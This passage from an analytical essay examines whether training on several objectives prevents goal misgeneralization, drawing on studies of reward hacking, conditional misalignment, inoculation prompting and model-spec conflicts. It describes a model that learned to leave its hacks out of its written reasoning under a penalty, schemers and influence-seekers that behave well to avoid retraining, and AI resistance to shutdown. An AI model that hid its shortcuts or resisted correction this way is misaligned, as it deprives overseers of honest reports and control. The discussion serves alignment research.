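Pope would judge how predictable training is by looking at the actions it reinforced instead of comparing an outer objective with a learned goal. He cites experiments in offline reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. These systems often performed well and safely even when the recorded rewards were all zero or had the wrong sign. In these cases, the recorded behaviour mattered more than the objective. But according to the same research, systems that learn from their own actions, as language models do in reinforcement learning, are sensitive to the choice of rewards.

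Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system in a new environment. A brain learns throughout life, so a person who grows up today is the result of a new training run in new surroundings, and an ancestor was the result of a different run. He argues that comparing the two gives no evidence about what one trained model will do when its situation changes. This is a good objection to treating contraception as a distribution shift for a single learner, but it applies less well to inborn likings, which selection shaped in one environment and people still have in another.

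Pope's approach can accommodate a plural objective. Twenty different scores reinforce more kinds of behaviour, which leaves a longer history to predict from. But one history can support several predictions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI-controlled mouse to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Either choice would have continued the reinforced pattern, the gem by colour and the line by shape. The mouse went to the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in the list of reinforced movements shows that it would.

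Something similar happens in language models. Anthropic trained models on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of those preferences. The models afterwards showed two different sets of values in areas such as art and transport. Pope could count the documents as part of the history, but predicting the result then requires a theory of how the documents and examples combine.

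### Moving the coin

A trainer can also try to rule out wrong goals by varying the training situations. The CoinRun experiment, also from Langosco and colleagues, is the standard demonstration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The game generates a new layout for every level, but the agent still learned to run to the right-hand end, where the coin always was.

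After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still got it fairly often, because a player running to the right often bumps into it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. But the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. Rewarding one thing therefore produced two different proxies in the same system.

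When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and more randomness helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to let the agent find coins anywhere.

Other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide, even though it was no longer reliable, until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that with ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted until about 10% of the levels separated the goal from the proxy in two of their games, and about 1% in a third.

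They also explain why rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible score on the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can therefore produce this mouse.

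Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to solve this by choosing levels according to the agent's *regret*, which is the best achievable score on a level minus the score the agent gets. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps giving it those levels. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

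In practice, the method's best version avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels distinguished it from the right one. But this version was given the best achievable score for every level. In the most complex game, one version that estimated that score instead did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the reward is still correct in the unusual levels, where a developer may be least able to judge a model's behaviour.

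All of this variety was in the situations. The coin was worth 10 points wherever it was, so the objective stayed unitary in all three senses. CoinRun therefore supports training in varied situations, but it isn't evidence that a plural objective helps.

Adding a second standard could sometimes rule out a proxy. Suppose a chatbot can give a truthful answer, which users rate 6 and a fact-checker rates 10, or a flattering one, which users rate 9 and the fact-checker rates 4. If only users' ratings count, training favours flattery. If both ratings have equal weight, the truthful answer wins 8 to 6.5. If users' ratings have a weight of 0.8 and the fact-checker's 0.2, flattery wins 8 to 6.8. A new standard rules out a proxy only if the proxy scores badly on it and it has enough weight. A new standard can also make flattery more likely, as OpenAI found when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the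 training signals for GPT-4o.

### Varied training in language models

Some evidence from language models supports varied training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, without tools that would let the model act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations of this kind and added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied background instructions, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Performance on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios then improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

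However, varied conversations did little without the right reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations about fifteen traits but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

Variety in the training data also has to break the right connection. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The harmless recipes made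 the training more varied, but every fish recipe still contained poison. Adding harmless fish recipes would have been the equivalent of moving the coin, because fish would no longer have always come with poison.

The training examples taught the model to put poison in fish recipes, so that behaviour wasn't a mistaken proxy. The model added harmful behaviour in conversations unrelated to recipes. The result is therefore most relevant to training that favours different things in different contexts. A model can learn to behave one way when certain cues are present and another way everywhere else, rather than averaging what training favours into one moderate character.

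Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and code with security flaws. With 20% flawed code in the mixture, 22.3% of the model's answers were harmful when the instructions asked for an answer formatted as a program. Without that cue, the figure stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. Training on the flawed code first and then on 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the problem either.

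How far good behaviour spreads also varies between methods and models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems. The training had an effect on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. On realistic conversations and tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI.

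Even widely varied training can't distinguish between two goals that score equally well in every situation a trainer can arrange. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model may learn to simulate whoever evaluates its answers instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Variety may therefore leave reward-seeking in place.

### Several proxies instead of one

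If a model will learn proxies anyway, learning several may be safer than learning one. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues argue this in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), using examples from brains, societies and genes. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. Other circuits learn more flexible goals, and the brain keeps arbitrating between them. Each goal is a proxy for fitness, and together they track fitness better than any one of them would if an animal pursued it to excess. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues regard addiction as the result of this system getting stuck on a single goal.

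The simulated bird from Singh and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since it ate far more worms when it also valued novelty. But humans, the natural selection argument's main example of failure, also have many proxies. Their mixture of desires may have protected them from starving in pursuit of sex, or from eating while a predator approached, but it didn't lead men to take an interest in donating to sperm banks, which would spread their genes.

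Soares argues that a partial match with human values would not be enough. If an AI cared about goodness, friendship, art and fun alongside some alien goals, he thinks the mismatch would probably grow once the AI left its training environment and started to optimize in earnest, because the best outcomes by two similar standards can be very different. He expects that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. He presents this claim as stronger and more controversial than the claim that humans don't maximize fitness.

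Whether a partial match is acceptable depends partly on how the things people value combine. Suppose people value four things, and an AI divides 16 units of resources equally among those it cares about. If the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If the value is the product of the four amounts, each thing is essential.

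| Valued things the AI cares about | Share of the best result, if they can replace one another | Share of the best result, if each is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 87% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' argument fits the middle column, where every additional proxy helps. Soares's pessimism fits the last column, where an AI that shares three of our four values still produces a worthless future.

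The AI's own preferences also matter. Suppose it cares about all four things and four alien ones, and its interest in each declines as it gets more, following the same square root. It then gives 2 units to each of the eight, and people get 71% of the best possible result in the first case but only about 6% in the second. If its interest never declines, and it values each unit given to an alien goal at 1.1 and each unit given to anything else at 1, it gives all 16 units to alien goals. People then get nothing in either case, even though the AI cares about everything they value.

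An animal's interest in something usually declines as it gets more of it. Eating, for example, reduces hunger and leaves room for other drives. A training process that rewards several traits doesn't guarantee the same for a model. If the score is a weighted sum, for instance, a model can do well by giving up one trait completely whenever another adds slightly more to the score.

Soares describes a more hopeful reply to his argument. An AI has to work through smaller goals that may resemble ours, and it has to live among others who treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Such pressures helped make humans fair, honest and cooperative, and they might do the same for an AI, so it might treat people well even if its other interests were strange. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

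Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also recommend having diverse AI systems with different objectives, so that no single failure affects them all. Their proposal concerns many systems rather than one system with many objectives, but both approaches depend on the proxies failing in different ways. If three graders each miss 10% of false answers and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of false answers get past all three, compared with 10% if they all miss the same ones.

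## Does a plural objective strengthen the inference by leaving nothing definite to internalize?

A plural objective could also make misalignment more likely. If evolution produced no matching goal even from what Yudkowsky calls a "very exact, very simple loss function", a complicated objective seems even less likely to produce one. Yudkowsky comes close to this conclusion in point 22 of *AGI Ruin*. He argues that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why training can find it. He sees no similar core of alignment, and certainly none that gradient descent could find more easily than natural selection could have found a desire for inclusive fitness.

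A plural objective might also be indefinite. If training rewards both helpfulness and safety but never determines how much of one to give up for the other, a model may have no complete goal to adopt.

### From a simple objective to a complicated one

The step from a simple target to a complicated one relies on two doubtful assumptions, that fitness was a simple target and that complexity is what makes a target hard to internalize.

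Fitness is simple to state, but a goal's simplicity for a learner depends on the concepts the learner already has. Early humans had no concept of a gene, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty, help and harm before anyone rewards its answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learner needs 2 units of information to pick out a concept it has, 30 to build one it lacks, and 3 to set the weight of one aim relative to another.

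| Goal | Concepts | Trade-offs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfamiliar quantity | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Five familiar aims | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 22 |
| Ten familiar aims | 10 × 2 = 20 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 47 |

Familiarity can outweigh the number of aims. A goal with five familiar aims is easier to represent than one with a single unfamiliar quantity, although a goal with ten familiar aims is harder. In the five-aim goal, the trade-offs are harder to represent than the aims themselves. Even when a goal is easy to represent, training still has to connect it to what the model does.

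Yudkowsky blames complexity for only part of the problem. In point 24 he describes two approaches to alignment. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. He thinks developers can't teach this on the first try because it is "too weird and complicated". The other is to build a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't share all our values but lets people correct it and shut it down. He considers this slightly less hopeless, and his objection to it has little to do with complexity. An AI can't achieve its goals once it has been shut down, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. He compares training for corrigibility to taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555.

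A plural objective may even be easier to learn because it can provide more feedback. Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, blames the loose connection between fitness and human desires on sparse rewards. In natural selection, the only guidance about which alleles were good was how common each one was. Developers can give as much guidance as they like. For example, a single pass-or-fail grade for an essay carries at most one bit of information, but separate pass-or-fail grades for accuracy, clarity and courtesy carry up to three.

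Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that a good future might require specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which means picking out about one possibility in 10³⁰. He thinks today's methods might supply a few of those bits. He compares using these methods to training a text generator on Shakespeare's surviving plays in the hope of recovering the lost ones. The generator would do vastly better than a random program but still have almost no chance of recovering them.

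A hundred yes-or-no judgements could supply 100 bits if each one ruled out half of the remaining goals. But a judgement rules out nothing when all the remaining goals lead to the same answer, and more judgements of the same kind don't help. Human graders also make mistakes, which Yudkowsky describes in point 20 as regular and predictable. The goal "produce what graders approve of" is close to "be accurate, clear and courteous", but it fits the grades better wherever the graders are wrong. Separate grades make a plural target easier to learn only if they are correct and cover situations where the candidate goals conflict.

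### When training leaves the trade-off open

Suppose a model cares about help and safety, with positive weights a and b. Each request offers it a change in help, h, and a change in safety, s, compared with refusing. It accepts if

a × h + b × s > 0

In training, the model learns to accept a request worth (3, −1), such as a question about the usual dose of a common medicine. This requires 3a > b, so a/b must be above 1/3. The model also learns to refuse a request worth (1, −3), which requires a < 3b, so a/b must be below 3. Every ratio between 1/3 and 3 gets a perfect score.

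Later someone asks the model to run a hospital's whole prescription system, which is worth (10, −4). The model accepts if 10a > 4b, which means a/b > 0.4. A model with a ratio of 0.5 takes the job and one with a ratio of 0.35 turns it down, even though training did not distinguish between them.

Whether either model has made a mistake depends on how the developers scored the training. They may have used a formula with fixed weights, such as 0.7 for help and 0.3 for safety. The hospital job then scores 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, so the model that refuses is wrong by the formula used in training. The training cases didn't reveal the weights, just as the CoinRun levels didn't reveal that the coin mattered. But the developers may instead have rewarded acceptance in one stage of training and refusal in another, without setting an exchange rate between help and safety. Then no computed objective determines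 whether the model should take the hospital job. There is no correct ratio, so the model can't adopt a right or wrong one.

A plural objective with fixed weights strengthens the natural selection argument a little, because the model could also get the ratio of the weights wrong. If the objectives have no exchange rate, the model won't internalize a complete outer objective, but only because no complete objective exists. That is no reason to expect the model to do anything its developers would object to.

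An open ratio is also fairly easy to narrow. The range from 1/3 to 3 spans a factor of 9, and one more case, worth (2, −2), reduces this to a factor of 3 by showing whether the ratio is above or below 1. If each new case splits the remaining range in the same way, five cases in total reduce it to a factor of about 1.07. Twenty aims would have nineteen such ratios, still few compared with the number of examples in a training run.

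The form of the trade-off is harder to teach. Instead of using constant weights alone, the model might count help and safety equally but never accept a loss of more than 2 points of safety. Like a model with only equal weights, it accepts (3, −1) and refuses (1, −3). But it refuses the hospital job, which the equal-weights model accepts because 10 − 4 = 6. The two models also differ on a job worth (1,000, −400), and on larger jobs like it. With constant weights, enough help can make up for any loss of safety, while the limit rules out large losses however much help they bring. You can't tell from small requests which rule a model follows, and the difference grows as the model becomes able to do bigger things. Leaving the form of the trade-off open is therefore more useful to someone arguing for the strong conclusion than leaving the ratio open.

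### What settles a trade-off that no score settles

A model has to do something when it meets the hospital job, so some ratio or rule will emerge from training even if nobody chose it. One influence is correlation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait that the reward doesn't target can spread because it tends to accompany answers that score well. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer keeps the same s throughout, then

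change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a user's hint, and only correct answers earn a reward. One step of training multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong answers by 0.7:

| Answer | Before | After |
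|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 40% | 48% |
| Correct, disagrees with the hint | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 10% | 7% |
| Wrong, disagrees with the hint | 30% | 21% |

Agreement with the hint rises from 50% to 55%, although the reward took no account of it.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small language model, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They measured how far an incorrect hint pulled the model's answers towards it, and the equation closely matched the changes in this pull during training. The equation holds by definition, so the match confirms that they could estimate its terms from samples. It doesn't explain why a trait correlates with success. In a simpler simulation, they kept the reward the same and varied how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with good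 answers. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

A model's readiness to take risks could change in the same way. If bold answers happened to be correct more often in training, the model would become bolder, and it might later accept the hospital job for that reason. But the reward in these experiments counted only one kind of outcome, so a single, definite objective can also leave a model with inclinations that nobody scored. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use measurements like these to see which way training is shifting an open trade-off.

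### Conflicts in a written specification

Written specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, could settle trade-offs that the scores leave open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how well specifications do this. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. AI models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. In other versions of the requests, the user leaned strongly towards one of the two values.

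Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Most of the models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios. Claude models consistently gave priority to ethical responsibility, Gemini models to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok to efficiency.

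Companies may want different things, so disagreement between their models doesn't show that any one company's target is indefinite. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share the published Model Spec. Three AI judges read the Spec and decided by majority vote whether each response complied with it. They found that all five models broke the Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to the Spec. For example, answering some requests could help either a legitimate researcher or someone with bad intentions. Answering may break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

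These are the cases in which a plural target has no definite content, but the figures probably overstate how common they are, because five models can all fail even when an acceptable answer exists. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all five refused, although Zhang and colleagues read the Spec as requiring them to write it. Such failures were also rare overall. In a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, all five models complied in 76.1% and all five failed in 1.1%, even though every scenario was built around a conflict of values.

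Ambiguity was more common than contradiction. Two judges agreed about 72% of the time. They faulted about 40% of the responses on average, and if they had decided independently at that rate, they would have agreed about 52% of the time. Their agreement therefore scores 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For instance, they disagreed about whether a model should rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. One judge thought the family was free to adapt its own material, and another thought the model was right to push back.

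Answers of very different quality can also comply with the Spec. A user who felt in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected while others offered no alternative, and the judges passed them all. A document like this rules out many answers but doesn't identify a best one, so a model can follow it completely and still have considerable freedom.

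### Good behaviour in one setting and bad behaviour in another

If training favours different things in different settings, a model may learn separate habits for each. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case of this in November 2025, using a model that had learned *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) on programming tasks from the company's real training. After they gave it safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier example of the pattern they found with poisoned fish recipes and insecure code.

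Dubiński and colleagues also tested *inoculation prompting*, a remedy that Anthropic has used in its own training. Developers add a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in that context, such as permission to cheat on a programming task. They hope the model will learn to cheat when it has permission, rather than learn that it is the sort of model that cheats. In the experiments, the method prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions. But the added statement then triggered misbehaviour, including kinds that had never appeared in training. Harmless instructions of a similar form also triggered misbehaviour, as did instructions with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

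The developers' condition was definite in this case, since the behaviour was acceptable if the prompt allowed it and unacceptable otherwise. Vagueness in the target therefore can't explain why the models learned a different condition, which depended partly on the form of the prompt. Here too, several rules fit the same examples, but these rules concern when each standard applies.

Results like these also affect how much one can infer from good test scores. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging for the tasks in the report, but weaker evidence about settings like those where cheating was once rewarded, unless the testers included them.

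Two scores can also combine in a way that nobody intended. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end.

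The drop of 61% makes the change in openness look larger than it probably was. If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The model mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the last 126, a decrease of only a tenth. The number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed about the same. So the penalty probably caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned, but this comparison doesn't show whether it caused any of the additional hacking.

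The computed objective was definite here too. Training rewarded solutions that scored well and penalized reasoning that revealed a shortcut, and a model that cheats without mentioning it scores well on both. The model changed in the direction the scores favoured. The problem was that the scores didn't match what Google wanted. The accident is good evidence that an extra score can teach concealment, but it gives little support to the idea that a plural objective leaves a model with nothing to internalize.

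### How several aims can form a definite target

A target can be definite even if it has several aims and no weights for trading them off. Suppose a written specification puts safety first, honesty second and helpfulness third, and a lower aim decides only between options that are equal on the higher ones. No amount of helpfulness can then make up for the slightest loss of honesty. If the aims can vary continuously, no single numerical score can reproduce this ranking of options, but the ranking still settles every choice in which the model knows how the options compare on each aim.

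A strict ranking is rarely what developers want. It would make the model refuse the question about medicine, worth (3, −1), because refusing is slightly safer. Nearly every useful answer carries some small risk, so safety would decide almost every case. A limit works better, such as "Weigh help and safety equally, but never give up more than 2 points of safety", which allows the medicine question and rules out the hospital job.

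Writing such a rule down has an advantage over teaching it by example. To learn the limit from examples, a model would need to see large, tempting requests that it should refuse, and developers may be unable to stage these realistically or safely. A specification can cover them in one sentence, but that sentence still has to influence the model. The inoculation experiments show that a model can learn a condition other than the one in its instructions. Zhang and colleagues' judges also disagreed with each other, which shows that careful readers can interpret the same rule differently.

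A target can also be worth adopting without settling every conflict. Human values are plural in this way. A father of two has no exact rate for trading one child's happiness against the other's, and he may not know what to do when both need him at once. He can still love both for their own sake, and a stranger could easily tell if he neglected them, so he seems to have something definite to care about. A model could likewise care about honesty and kindness without a formula for every case in which the truth would hurt someone.

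This suggests that a model that had internalized a plural target would pursue each of the aims for its own sake, including in new situations. When the aims conflicted, it would stay within whatever limits the target sets, but within those limits it could resolve the conflict in more than one way without failing.

### When a model is misaligned without an exact standard

Suppose developers would be content with any ratio a/b between 0.5 and 2 and have set no limit on lost safety. Some choices are then clearly right or wrong, and others are open:

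| Request (help, safety) | A model accepts if a/b is above | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −4) | 0.40 | should accept |
| (3, −2) | 0.67 | may accept or refuse |
| (4, −4) | 1 | may accept or refuse |
| (1, −3) | 3 | should refuse |

By this standard, a model is misaligned if it makes a choice that no acceptable ratio supports. The sperm donation case relied on the same idea, since men who don't donate fall short on every plausible measure of fitness. "Misaligned" still has a clear meaning in both cases, although it no longer applies to every choice.

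A series of choices can be wrong even if either option was acceptable in each one. Suppose a model receives four requests worth (3, −2), meaning 3 units of help and 2 of harm, and three worth (4, −4). It refuses the first four and accepts the other three, for a total of (12, −12). The opposite choices would have totalled (12, −8), which is the same amount of help with less harm. No ratio of the weight on help to the weight on harm justifies the model's choices, because accepting (4, −4) requires a ratio above 1 and refusing (3, −2) requires one below 0.67. Developers can therefore find faults in a model's overall behaviour even when they have no opinion about any individual decision.

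The outcomes that the strong conclusion predicts aren't among the open cases. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that doesn't kill everyone is out of reach. He says he isn't asking for one that captures exact human values or resolves moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Killing everyone is terrible by any weighting of helpfulness, honesty and safety that a developer might accept, so a model that did so would have failed by a definite standard. Someone who predicts this has to explain why models would miss the clear part of the target, and unclear trade-offs elsewhere don't explain that.

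Fixing every trade-off in advance can even be dangerous. A request worth (1,000,000, −400,000) has the same threshold as the hospital job, 0.4, so it is worth accepting at every ratio between 0.5 and 2. The developers chose that range with small requests in mind, and they may be horrified by what it implies for enormous ones. They could instead leave such cases open and instruct the model to ask people before it acts. But the model would then have to defer to people even when its other aims favour going ahead, and Yudkowsky expects this corrigibility to break down in a very capable system.

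## Can varied training produce a single learned goal?

A model trained on many tasks, each with its own score, could learn the single aim of scoring well, which helps on all of them, instead of a separate aim for each. Similarly, a student with twenty courses and twenty examiners benefits in every exam from being good at guessing what examiners want, whereas knowing the history syllabus won't help in the chemistry exam. A student with only one course has less reason to develop that skill.

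Training on several objectives could encourage reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades it. Such a model would pursue something close to the score its training computes, which shouldn't happen if the natural selection argument is right.

### Three kinds of motive that earn the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. For example, if picking up rubbish earns reward, training strengthens a circuit that makes a robot more likely to pick up rubbish. Some patterns are motives, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a particular outcome.

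Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is an AI that writes programs. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose one of ten tests contains a mistake. A correct program passes nine tests, but a program that detects the faulty test and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it gets all ten. A model whose only motive is to write correct programs scores one point less, so training favours motives that lead a model to write the second program. They describe three kinds of motive that can lead a model to the top score.

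*Fitness-seekers* aim to be selected by training, or aim for something that leads almost directly to selection. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which aims for a high score on its current task. An influence-seeker aims to keep its own patterns shaping the AI's behaviour after training, and would give up some reward to do so.

*Schemers* have a goal they can only achieve if training selects them, such as making a vast number of paperclips in the distant future. They score well because training would otherwise remove them before they could pursue that goal.

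A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that together earn a top score. One might combine a wish to pass every test, even a faulty one, with a wish to please the reward model. Each motive may be active only in certain contexts. Human desires look like a kludge, so the natural selection argument suggests that AI training would produce one too.

All three return the wrong answer on the faulty test, so they get the same score. They behave differently in other situations. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. The AI knows that the developers will probably retrain it if it accepts.

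| Motive | Faulty test in training | Honest test | A safe chance to gain lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | exploits it | accepts | takes it if that raises the current score |
| Influence-seeker | exploits it | declines, to stay in use | takes it if that helps it stay in use |
| Schemer | exploits it | probably declines, to stay in use | probably takes it |
| Kludge | exploits it | depends on the motives in it | depends on the motives in it |
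| Wish to write correct programs | loses a point | declines, unless it also wants reward | has little use for it |

### Why many scores might favour one aim

A kludge does badly on a task if it has no suitable motive for it. If the AI nevertheless knows what would score well, training strengthens whatever part of it acts on that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing their training texts. A general pattern helps with many texts, so training reinforces it more often.

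Varied training favors reward-seeking most when it rewards several kinds of outcome. If one task rewards coins, another short proofs and a third polite answers, the tasks may have little in common except that each has a score. Varied situations with a single kind of outcome, as in CoinRun, favor reward-seeking much less. If a thousand games all reward collecting coins, "get coins" is as general an aim as "score well", and thinking about the score offers no advantage.

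Mallen and Shlegeris also think it highly plausible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one motive for each could be enough. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, had 21 reinforcement learning environments, but most used automatic checks. A model could have handled those with one motive, "pass whatever check this task has". That motive is hard to tell apart from reward-seeking, so a kludge with very few motives may behave much like a model with one.

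Doing what the developers want is a general aim too. It earns as much reward as reward-seeking on tasks with accurate scores, and falls behind only where the score is flawed. Using more graders makes a flaw more likely. If each grader independently has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that a model can exploit, the chance that at least one of twenty graders contains such a mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

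A motive can also survive without earning the highest score. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training pressure to evidence that shifts a prior belief without settling the matter. Today's models probably finish training without trying many of the tricks that would raise their scores, so they stay closer to what they learned from text. Other influences favour different motives. A single motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of them, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Habits tied to a context need less reasoning, which favours kludges.

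Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer must keep reasoning that a good score serves its long-term goal. If training never gives it reason to do anything but score well, it may lose this extra step and simply want a good score.

Developers also test a model before releasing it, which adds a standard that isn't part of the reward. A reward-seeker could fail an honest test and never be released. But if developers train against such failures, they may get an influence-seeker that behaves well in both training and tests in order to stay in use. An extra standard can therefore produce a different single goal, which leads the model to meet both the old standards and the new one.

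### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to ask when reinforcement learning (RL) would favour reward-seeking over local skills, meaning ways of doing well on one task without thinking about reward. Let p be the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. These attempts earn an average reward of r, and all others earn l. The average over all attempts is then

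p × r + (1 − p) × l

Training changes p, r and l. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the model represents each by an underlying number that can take any value, which an S-shaped function converts to the range from 0 to 1. If training moves the underlying numbers in whatever direction raises the average reward, they change at these rates:

- for the share p: p(1 − p)(r − l)
- for the reward-seeking skill r: A × p × r(1 − r)
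- for the local skill l: B × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The *learnabilities* A and B determine how fast each skill improves with practice. The share grows only while the *skill gap*, r − l, is positive.

Suppose an AI reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts and does better in those attempts, with r = 0.6 and l = 0.4. If both learnabilities are 1, the rates of change are about 0.002 for the share of attempts that reason about reward, 0.0024 for the reward-seeking skill and 0.24 for the local skill. The local skill improves about a hundred times as fast as the reward-seeking skill because it gets 99% of the practice. It soon overtakes the reward-seeking skill, and reward-seeking then becomes even rarer.

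*Physics of RL* finds that, with one task, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with a large skill advantage while the local skill improves slowly, or it can start without an advantage and improve quickly enough to gain one.

Adding more tasks introduces *transfer*, the extent to which practice on one task helps with another. The habit of thinking about reward can transfer, and so can skill at using those thoughts to get reward. Local skills can transfer too, though perhaps less. If all the tasks are alike in these respects and the benefits are additive, training on N tasks has the same effect as training on one task with learning 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast, where c is the transfer between any two tasks.

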